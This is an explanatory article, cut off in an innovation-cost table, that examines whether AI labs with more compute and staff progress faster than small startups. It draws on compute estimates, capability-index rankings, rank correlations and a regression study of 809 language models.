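# Do large AI labs with more compute and researchers make faster progress than small focused startups?

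## What lab size and speed of progress mean

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops its own AI models. The leading labs work at the frontier, the highest level of general AI capability that anyone has reached at a given date. Reaching it mainly takes researchers and compute, the calculation that computer chips do. Labs differ widely in how much they have of each. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each probably used the equivalent of more than a million top-end AI chips at the end of 2025, while some rivals with less than a tenth of the budget have released models less than a year behind the best. Whether larger labs also advance faster matters for forecasting AI in general, because the leading labs' spending on compute is multiplying every year and forecasts depend on how much extra progress that money buys.

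### How a lab makes a frontier model

Most of the work on a frontier model comes before the training run that produces it. Researchers test ideas, such as a change to the model's design or a new source of data, in small training runs. They drop many of these ideas and test the promising ones again at larger sizes, because a method that helps a small model can fail in a big one. They also use existing models to write synthetic training data and train some models that the lab never releases.

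The lab commits to the final training run only after that. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, the lab trains it further with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train this one model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. After testing, the lab releases the model and starts using compute for inference, which means running a trained model for customers or for the lab's own staff.

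Researchers decide which experiments to run and how to interpret the results, while the supply of chips limits the number and size of those experiments. Labs spend more on experiments than on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of the final runs for models released by two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, and compares it with the research costs the labs disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% in an earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, anyone who judges a lab's size by the training compute of its best-known model is counting only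 a small part of its research effort.

### Measures of size

Total compute is all the computing power a lab uses, including what it uses to serve customers. R&D compute is the part used for research, experiments and training. Experiment compute is R&D compute minus the final training runs of released models. Research headcount is the number of people doing the research.

Total compute and R&D compute can rank labs differently. A lab with a popular chatbot may have a huge amount of compute overall but only a modest amount for research. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a dataset guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. A rival with hardly any customers could therefore match OpenAI's R&D compute with about half the chips. R&D compute is more relevant to how a lab's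 size affects its speed of progress, but outsiders can usually estimate total compute better.

Because AI chips vary in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. The conversion uses theoretical peak speeds, which real workloads do not reach.

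Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so published totals are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's total by taking the electrical power that the company reported, assuming that its fleet resembles the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and dividing by the power each chip draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives nearly the same answer for the end of 2025 but about 30% more for the end of 2024. The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but a memo from OpenAI to its investors put Anthropic's power capacity at around three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could explain some of the difference. Google DeepMind's total is even harder to estimate, because its parent company rents much of its vast fleet to outsiders and uses more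 for advertising and search, and nobody outside Google knows exactly how much the lab gets. Epoch AI's 90% range for DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

Staff counts have a similar boundary problem. Epoch AI collects them from company statements and press reports, and for Google it counts only the AI division. OpenAI's figure covers the whole company, including many support workers, while Google's leaves out similar workers outside DeepMind. Google's figure may also miss people who work on AI in other divisions. Labs also differ in how much work they send to contractors. Neither figure is a count of researchers, so comparing the two is weak evidence of which lab has more of them.

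### Meanings of speed

When people call one lab faster than another, they may mean that it has reached a higher level of capability, that it is improving more quickly, or that it is more efficient, getting more capability from a given amount of compute. The example of two invented labs, Large and Small, shows how much these three measures can differ. Higher scores are better.

| | Large | Small |
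|---|---|---|
| R&D compute (H100-equivalents) | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| Researchers | 2,000 | 200 |
| Best model's score in January | 146 | 136 |
| Best model's score a year later | 160 | 154 |
| Gain over the year | 14 | 18 |
| Training compute of its first model to score 154 | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Large has the better model at both dates, so a customer would choose it. Small improved more over the year, and it reached a score of 154 with a quarter of the training compute. An investor who assumed both labs would keep improving at these rates would expect Small to catch up in another eighteen months.

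The investor could easily be wrong. If Large improved steadily, it passed 154 about five months before Small did, and some of Large's methods may have been public by the time Small trained its model. Economists call it spillover when a firm uses knowledge from another firm's research without paying for that research. Small may also have trained its model on the outputs of Large's model (distillation). Either would speed up Small's improvement and cut its costs without putting it ahead of Large. A fair test of efficiency has to compare models of equal capability from around the same date and account for whose experiments produced the method.

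### Measuring capability in points and months

Most comparisons of labs need a single score for each model. Individual benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, work poorly over long periods because the best models soon score near 100% on the easy ones and early models score near zero on the hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and each model has scores on at least four of the benchmarks.

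The method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. If one group of models has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C, the results on B link the two groups. The statistical model gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and looks for the values that best fit all the scores together:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

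A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases beyond that point. Success on a hard benchmark is better evidence that a model is strong than success on one that every recent model passes. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The zero is arbitrary too, so dividing a score by a lab's compute is meaningless.

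*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, does not use release dates or compute in its fit. If compute directly raised scores, the index would have a built-in link between size and capability. Google DeepMind, one of the labs the index ranks, funded the paper, though Epoch AI holds full rights over the index.

Dividing a gap in points by the yearly rise in the best score converts it to years. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. At 15 points a year, Small's final deficit of 6 points in the table is just under five months. At the earlier rate, it would be nine months. In a later fit with data up to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

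Inkling-Small, which the startup Thinking Machines released in July 2026, scored 150.2. The trend line passed that score in August 2025, so the model was about eleven months behind the trend. The uncertainty in its score alone widens that estimate to between ten and fourteen months. A gap of a point or two between labs means little.

The index has other weaknesses. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Several of the smaller labs release such models, so they may be further behind the frontier than their scores indicate. Scores also change slightly whenever the index is refitted with new data.

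A deeper objection is that the index's points may not be evenly spaced. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. If that is right, Small's 18 points and Large's 14 are hard to compare, because the two labs covered different parts of the scale. The objection affects months behind the frontier less, because that measure depends on when the best models reached a given level, and stretching the scale does not change the order in which models reached it.

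Public scores also lag behind labs' internal models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model, on November 9, 2026, after its own engineers had used them on large software projects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had just estimated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimate concerned an internal model one generation later than the released one. At a rate of progress of 15 points a year, a lab that holds back a finished model two months longer than its rival loses 2.5 points in the public ranking. If large labs hold models back longer, public data understate the advantage of size.

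### The labs and the two hypotheses

The debate involves three kinds of lab. The incumbents, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have the most compute and large staffs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) defines compute-poor followers as labs with roughly a tenth of the incumbents' compute. Many followers are Chinese, and many release open-weight models. They can do well by reproducing what the incumbents have already shown to work. Neolabs, such as Thinking Machines, are heavily funded research startups, usually founded since 2023 by people who left the leading labs. They typically hope to find something the incumbents have missed.

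One hypothesis is that larger labs make faster progress. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and test ideas at scales smaller labs can't reach. Some inventions also help more in larger training runs; Epoch AI gives the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as an example. Rich labs can also outbid others for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, a Chinese lab following the leaders, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Past inventions also support the hypothesis, since Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that relate performance to compute, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

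The rival hypothesis is that focus and ideas matter more than size. A shortage of compute pushes small labs towards methods that use less of it, and DeepSeek has developed several. An incumbent loses far more when a full-scale experiment fails, which gives it a reason to keep using proven methods. Large research staffs may also waste effort because people duplicate one another's work or wait for the same results. Economists describe this with a parallelisation penalty (λ), which captures how far progress falls short of doubling when research effort at one time doubles. How much talented researchers can do with few chips depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another.

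Epoch AI concludes that scale gives large labs the advantage, but grants that the evidence is thin. It argues that small labs can offset a compute gap only with advantages that large labs don't share equally, because a technique that helps both equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. Inventing new techniques would therefore help small labs catch up only if they were better at it than large labs, which Epoch AI doubts. Ideas also spread in both directions, since large labs read their rivals' papers too. Distillation does favour the labs that are behind, and Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks the gap several-fold without closing it.

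A third possibility, between the two hypotheses, is that a lab's size does not predict its speed. This could happen because size contributes little to research, or because it contributes a great deal but the benefits spread to small labs, which then progress at the same pace as large ones. Labs' scores would look much the same in both cases, but in the second, small labs would slow down as soon as the large ones did.

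## Comparing the leading labs by compute, staff and model rank

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX probably have more compute for frontier AI than any other developers. If size gives a lab an advantage, the largest of the five should have the best models. This is easy to check, but five labs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Compute and staff at the five labs

The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's total compute in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The staff counts, from autumn 2025, come from Heninger's *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025), which draws on press reports and market research firms. Meta Superintelligence Labs is the division that develops Meta's frontier models. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models.

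| Lab | Compute | 90% range | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 3,700–7,400 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 6,700 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 2,300 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | under 2,300 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | under 2,300 |

The true order of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could easily be the reverse, and so could that of Anthropic and Meta. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two data centres in Memphis that outsiders know a lot about.

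The estimates for DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how Google and Meta divide their chips internally. Epoch AI starts from the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69% were running. Half of those served Google's cloud business, and Epoch AI attributes 35% of that half and 57% of the other half to DeepMind. Meta also needs chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements on its social networks. Epoch AI guesses that Meta's AI lab gets about half of the company's compute, but the share could be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

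Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. The estimate for Anthropic includes the chips used for this, but the estimate for OpenAI probably doesn't. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

Market research firms put OpenAI's staff at about 7,400, roughly twice the number in press reports. The lower count fits better with OpenAI's revenue. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI was earning about $6.5 million per employee in May 2026. With 7,400 employees, that would have meant annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of $48 billion. The revenue figures in Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) imply that OpenAI began the year at only about $21 billion. If the press reports are right, DeepMind has the largest staff of the five labs.

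OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was 80% of OpenAI's planned quarterly average for 2026, whereas its cloud bill in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The true ratio for the third quarter is probably below 80%, since OpenAI's spending was presumably also rising through the year.

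### How the labs use their compute

OpenAI split its compute evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, which gave it around 900,000 H100-equivalents for R&D. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, so about 60% of its compute spending went to R&D. If Anthropic also used 60% of its chips for R&D, it had roughly 720,000 H100-equivalents for that work. On that assumption, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was about 25% in R&D compute, compared with 46% in total compute.

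DeepMind may have had more R&D compute than either. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 in a category that is mainly shared AI research. That is less than the $19 billion OpenAI spent on R&D, but DeepMind pays much less for each unit of compute because it mostly uses Google's own chips. Based on this, Epoch AI tentatively estimates DeepMind's R&D compute at around a million H100-equivalents.

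Denain and Wu found that final training runs took a small share of R&D compute spending at labs with very different budgets. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Over roughly comparable twelve-month periods, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. OpenAI thus spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs, but about 41 times as much on other R&D compute, which is mostly for experiments.

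A lab that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its R&D compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Excluding the training runs for MiniMax's Hailuo video models lowers its share from 22.6% to about 12%, but the lower figure is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could not also exclude the Hailuo experiments from MiniMax's total R&D compute.

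Labs spend more on compute than on people. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on its staff. Compute made up 70% of Anthropic's total expenses in 2025.

### Where the labs' best models rank

The next table shows each lab's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as of September 1, 2026, based on Epoch AI's data. The months behind are counted from the date the trend line passed each lab's score. For Meta, that date was mid-December 2025. The last column shows how much each lab's best score had risen in a year.

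| Lab | Best model | Score | Months behind trend | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 2.3 | 18.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.0 | 11.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 8.5 | 22.1 |

No lab had set a new record since June while the trend line kept rising, so even Anthropic was behind the trend. OpenAI was less than a month behind Anthropic, DeepMind four and a half months, and Meta about six.

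These gaps can change quickly. In February 2026, Meta's best model was still Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025. Meta was then about 17 months behind the frontier based on the index's current scores, or 19.5 months based on an earlier version. Two months later, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI division, and the gap fell to six months. Between September 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic rose from fourth of the five labs to first, and SpaceXAI fell from second to fourth.

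Some of this evidence is consistent with larger labs having an advantage. The three labs with the most compute had the three best scores, which would happen one time in ten if compute made no difference. Among those three, though, the lab with the least compute came first. DeepMind had about a third more compute than Anthropic and nearly three times the staff, but its best model was more than four months behind. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because its top-scoring model came from its smaller Flash line and it has since released Gemini 4.

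### Correlating size with rank

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* labs, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a lab's two ranks.

| Lab | Rank by compute | Rank by score | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
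| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

The correlation between staff size and model rank is between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more people and whether Meta's lab was larger than SpaceXAI. The available counts don't settle either question. The correlation is 0.6 or 0.7 with the higher count for OpenAI, and 0.5 or 0.6 with the lower one. The five labs rank in nearly the same order by staff as by compute, so this comparison cannot show which of the two matters more.

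Chance often produces a correlation as large as 0.6 among five labs. If size had no connection with scores, all 120 possible orderings of the labs would be equally likely, and 42 of them (35%) would give a correlation of at least 0.6 in one direction or the other. Researchers usually require a probability below 5% before they call a result statistically significant. With five labs, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal meets that threshold, with a combined probability of 2 in 120, or 1.7%. If just two neighbouring labs in a perfect match swap places, the correlation falls to 0.9 and the probability rises to 8.3%. A correlation of 0.6 would be significant only with at least twelve labs.

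The figure also depends heavily on the measure used. In an earlier fit of the same index, Epoch AI had GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5, at 161.3 against 161.0. Swapping those two labs in the ranking raises the correlation with compute to 0.8. In September 2026, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of a rival index from Artificial Analysis (2026), so the two labs are still nearly level.

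On narrower tasks, the order can be very different. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests whether AI agents can do professional tax work, including spotting problems that the client has missed. Anthropic's best model came first, followed by those of Meta, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google. This order has a correlation of −0.5 with compute. However, Anthropic's model passed only 10.8% of attempts, and only a few percentage points separated the other four labs.

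Ranking the labs by R&D compute could weaken the link further. Meta has not disclosed how it divides its compute, but if 80% went to R&D, it had more R&D compute than Anthropic. The likely order would then be DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, and the correlation with September's scores would be 0.1.

### Size and the rate of improvement

The question is how fast the labs' models improve, but the comparison so far covers only how good they are. Over the year to September 2026, Meta gained the most points, followed by Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The correlation between these gains and compute is 0.1. Meta distorts this correlation because it started from a very low score after a disappointing generation of models. Without Meta, the correlation is 0.4, but only four labs remain.

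The labs' gains in score match their growth in compute better than the amount of compute they have. Epoch AI estimates that between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, compute grew 5.7-fold at Anthropic, 4.5-fold at OpenAI and 3.8-fold at DeepMind. Their gains in score followed the same order, at 18.0, 11.7 and 11.3 points. Staff growth did too, and Heninger puts it at 2.4x a year for Anthropic, 2.0x for OpenAI and 1.4x for DeepMind.

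This ordering fits the idea that more compute and researchers speed up a lab's progress, but three labs would line up this way by chance one time in six. DeepMind's 2024 compute is also a rough guess, with a range of 214,000 to 775,000 H100-equivalents. A lab whose models are improving quickly also finds it easier to raise money for chips and staff.

### Labs outside the comparison

All five labs are large. OpenAI has less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, and differences in management, strategy or luck can easily outweigh a gap of that size. The gap between large and small labs is much wider. As Epoch AI points out, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

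Adding Z.ai and MiniMax raises the correlation from 0.6 across five labs to 0.86 across seven. Z.ai had more compute than MiniMax and a higher best score by September 2026, at 152.0 against 147.8. Both scored below all five of the larger labs, so each has the same rank on compute as on score. The correlation across seven labs is significant at the 5% level, for which the threshold is about 0.79.

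But the correlation also depends on which additional labs are included. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It scored 157.3, slightly above the best models from DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta, though Moonshot almost certainly has less compute than any of those three. Adding Moonshot as an eighth lab lowers the correlation to between 0.52 and 0.74, depending on whether it has more or less compute than Z.ai and MiniMax. Only the very top of that range is statistically significant.

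Choosing labs by their success tends to hide an advantage of size. Small labs usually get onto a list of leading labs by doing unusually well for their size, and those that fail rarely appear. A company as large as Meta stays on the list even when its models disappoint. A fair sample would include every lab that seriously tried to build a strong model, but most have no public compute figures.

### How good models pay for compute

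If larger labs have better models, the models may be the reason the labs are large. Good models attract customers, and the revenue and expected growth help the lab get more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that such growth enables the two companies to secure a larger share of the world's compute.

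Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute doubled from about $3 billion in that quarter to about $6 billion in the next. It signed large new contracts with Amazon and Google, and agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. The SpaceXAI deal moved compute from a lab with a weaker model to one with a stronger model. SpaceXAI is expanding Colossus 2, so it may still end up with more compute than before.

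The choice of date therefore matters. The correlation of 0.6 compares compute in December 2025 with scores the following September, so the success of models released in 2026 cannot have funded that compute. The success of earlier models could have, and ChatGPT's success since 2022 helps explain why OpenAI is so large. Using compute at the end of 2026 would be worse, because Anthropic's new chips would probably raise the correlation even if they had contributed nothing to the models that made the company successful.

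Labs can also get compute before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that Anthropic arranged much of the financing for its expansion before its revenue jumped. Investors presumably provided the money because they expected the models to sell.

Reverse causation should be weaker for Google and Meta because they can pay for AI research out of advertising, so their labs' compute depends much less on how well their models have sold. DeepMind had more compute than Meta's lab and a better model in September 2026, as one would expect if size helps. But Meta fell more than a year behind despite its compute, and still scored below SpaceXAI, which had less compute.

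### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set a new record, about one every seven and a half weeks.

Labs stayed ahead for much longer than single models did, because OpenAI often broke its own record. It made ten of the thirteen record-setting models and held first place for all but 39 of the 635 days between the releases of o1-mini and Claude Fable 5. Google led for the other 39, in two short spells. Something other than total compute must explain most of the difference between the two labs, because they had similar amounts at the end of 2024, a few months into this period. By one estimate, Google DeepMind had 420,000 H100-equivalents and OpenAI had 384,000.

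OpenAI's lead was also often small. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI took the record with GPT-5.3 Codex, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 1.2 points lower, a gap equivalent to about a month of progress. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the time.

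## Statistical studies of models and algorithmic innovations

Five labs are too few to settle whether size matters, but they and their smaller rivals have released hundreds of models. Researchers can use these models to estimate how much of the difference in performance is associated with training compute and how much with the developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. "Secret sauce" here means whatever lets one developer get better results than another from the same training compute.

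### A regression on 809 models

The study measures performance by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models run by the company Hugging Face. To estimate training compute, Mertens and colleagues multiplied each model's number of parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data, and then by six. They then fitted this equation:

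$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, where *y* is the score corrected for guessing. *C* is training compute, and β<sub>c</sub> is the gain from a tenfold increase in it. δ<sub>t</sub> depends only on which of three periods the model was released in, so it captures methods that spread to everyone. The developer effect ν<sub>j</sub> is the same for all of one developer's models, and ε is the remainder for each individual model.

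The estimate of β<sub>c</sub> is 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. That would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

Dividing a developer effect by β<sub>c</sub> turns it into an equivalent amount of compute. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, measured against a group of small developers. Its compute multiple is

$$10^{\nu_j/\beta_c} = 10^{1.407/0.789} = 10^{1.78} \approx 60$$

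A typical small developer would have needed about 60 times as much compute to match a Microsoft model from the same period. By the same conversion, shared progress between the first and last periods was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute.

The table gives the multiples for the ten main developers. The last column ranks them by developer effect in a separate regression on the larger half of their models.

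| Developer | Compute multiple, all models | Rank, larger models only |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 4 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 7 |
| SpaceXAI | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 8 |
| Google | 6 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 6 |

Efficiency does not follow company size in the full sample, where 01.AI, a Chinese startup founded in 2023, ranks well above Google and Meta. Among larger models the ranking changes completely, and three well-funded labs with mostly closed models take the top places. This would fit an advantage of size, but the ranking of larger models is based on only 61 models, and the compute figures for the largest closed ones are outsiders' guesses.

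The multiples are also very imprecise, because a small change in β<sub>c</sub> greatly changes the exponent. Raising β<sub>c</sub> by one standard error cuts Microsoft's multiple to 27, and lowering it by the same amount raises the multiple to about 230. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Compute, developer and luck

Differences in training compute explain 32% of the variation in performance across all 809 models and 45% across the main developers' 122 models. Depending on the sample, developer effects explain 14% to 34% and shared progress explains 3% to 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% is specific to individual models.

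That last share is surprisingly large. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile performs as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute. Some of this gap arises because developers tune certain models for particular tasks. On a test of difficult mathematics problems, the gap is 186-fold. But the overall gap also means that a single lab's training methods differ in efficiency nearly as much as those of the best and worst developers.

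The share explained by compute depends on how much compute varies in the sample, where models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. But the five leading labs differ by less than a factor of three in total compute. If their training runs differed by the same factor, the regression would predict a gap of less than 0.4 in log-odds, compared with 1.3 for the 41-fold spread within developers. The regression therefore gives little reason to expect the leading labs' models to rank in order of compute.

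Mertens and colleagues also looked for a link between the size of a developer's models and its efficiency. Developers whose models were ten times larger had compute multiples 6.6 lower, for example 3.4 instead of 10. The difference is large, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

### How much of the frontier is compute?

The study's best-known result is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. It comes from comparing Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of about 2.5 in log-odds, while estimated training compute rose 5,000-fold. The extra compute added 2.9 to the log-odds, shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. The model effect lowered the total by 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

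OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls to 2.1, which is still most of the gain.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without that website's estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the best model in the last period, with a score of 73.2%. They report that scaling still dominates, but this check has a serious problem in its compute estimate for DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The study's figure of 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP matches a calculation that counts all the parameters. Counting only those in use gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times the compute of Llama 2 70B.

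By the study's own estimate, four times the compute corresponds to a gain of about 0.5 in log-odds. The two scores differ by 1.8 (the paper's table gives 2.5, which does not match the scores), so compute would explain about a quarter of the improvement, compared with about four-fifths using the uncorrected figure. This is only a rough correction, because correcting the figures for every mixture-of-experts model would also change the regression's coefficients. Doing so would also make DeepSeek look much more efficient than it does in the table.

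The two comparisons suggest different routes to a strong model. OpenAI reached the top score with a huge training run, while DeepSeek came within 12 percentage points using less than a hundredth of the compute, even if the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is ten times too high.

Below the frontier, methods matter a great deal. By the end of the period, the smallest model from a main developer to score at least 15% needed one-fiftieth of the compute that the first one had. With small developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold. For the main developers, private methods and shared progress contributed about equally.

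### From models to labs

None of this directly measures the effect of a lab's size. The regression includes neither the number of researchers nor the compute used for experiments, which accounted for most of the R&D compute budget at the labs Denain and Wu examined.

The regression counts only a lab's larger training runs as scaling, so other benefits of its size could appear elsewhere in the results. If a large lab runs thousands of experiments and finds a better training recipe, the gain appears as a developer effect, or as shared progress if the lab publishes the recipe. A direct test would compare developer effects with each lab's experiment compute and research staff, but with ten developers and mostly secret budgets it would have little statistical power.

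Developer effects can also include the benefit of using other models in training. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models, used in distillation, among the possible components of "secret sauce". Microsoft's high multiple may come partly from its small Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as an example of what synthetic training data can do. The calculation doesn't count the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

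Labs also choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can bias estimates of progress. If labs with better methods also use more training data, a regression will attribute some of the methods' gains to the data and underestimate algorithmic progress. If labs with worse methods use more data to compensate, the regression will overestimate it. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of progress of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in a simulation of the first case and 93% in a simulation of the second.

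Whitfill was criticising *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. It assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Mertens and colleagues avoid this assumption by estimating a separate effect for each developer, but this only accounts for lasting differences between developers. If a lab saved its biggest training runs for its best methods, their estimates would still overstate the effect of compute.

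The sample also excludes reasoning models, because the study had no data on the compute they use while answering. Adding the ten reasoning models for which it had the other data, including OpenAI's o1, made progress at the frontier appear somewhat less dependent on scale. The data end in March 2025, so the regression provides little evidence about the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since then.

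A large developer effect gives a lab a lasting lead only if rivals can't copy its methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how low-budget AI systems catch up with the frontier, notes that secrecy could slow catch-up considerably. In its model, low-budget systems still catch up in the long run as long as some progress keeps spreading.

### What it costs to develop an innovation

Small labs might not need to copy if they had enough compute to invent better methods themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3. Where the original paper on an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett added up the compute used in all the experiments it reported and worked out the speed of the hardware.

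| Innovation | Purpose | Year | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Model design | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
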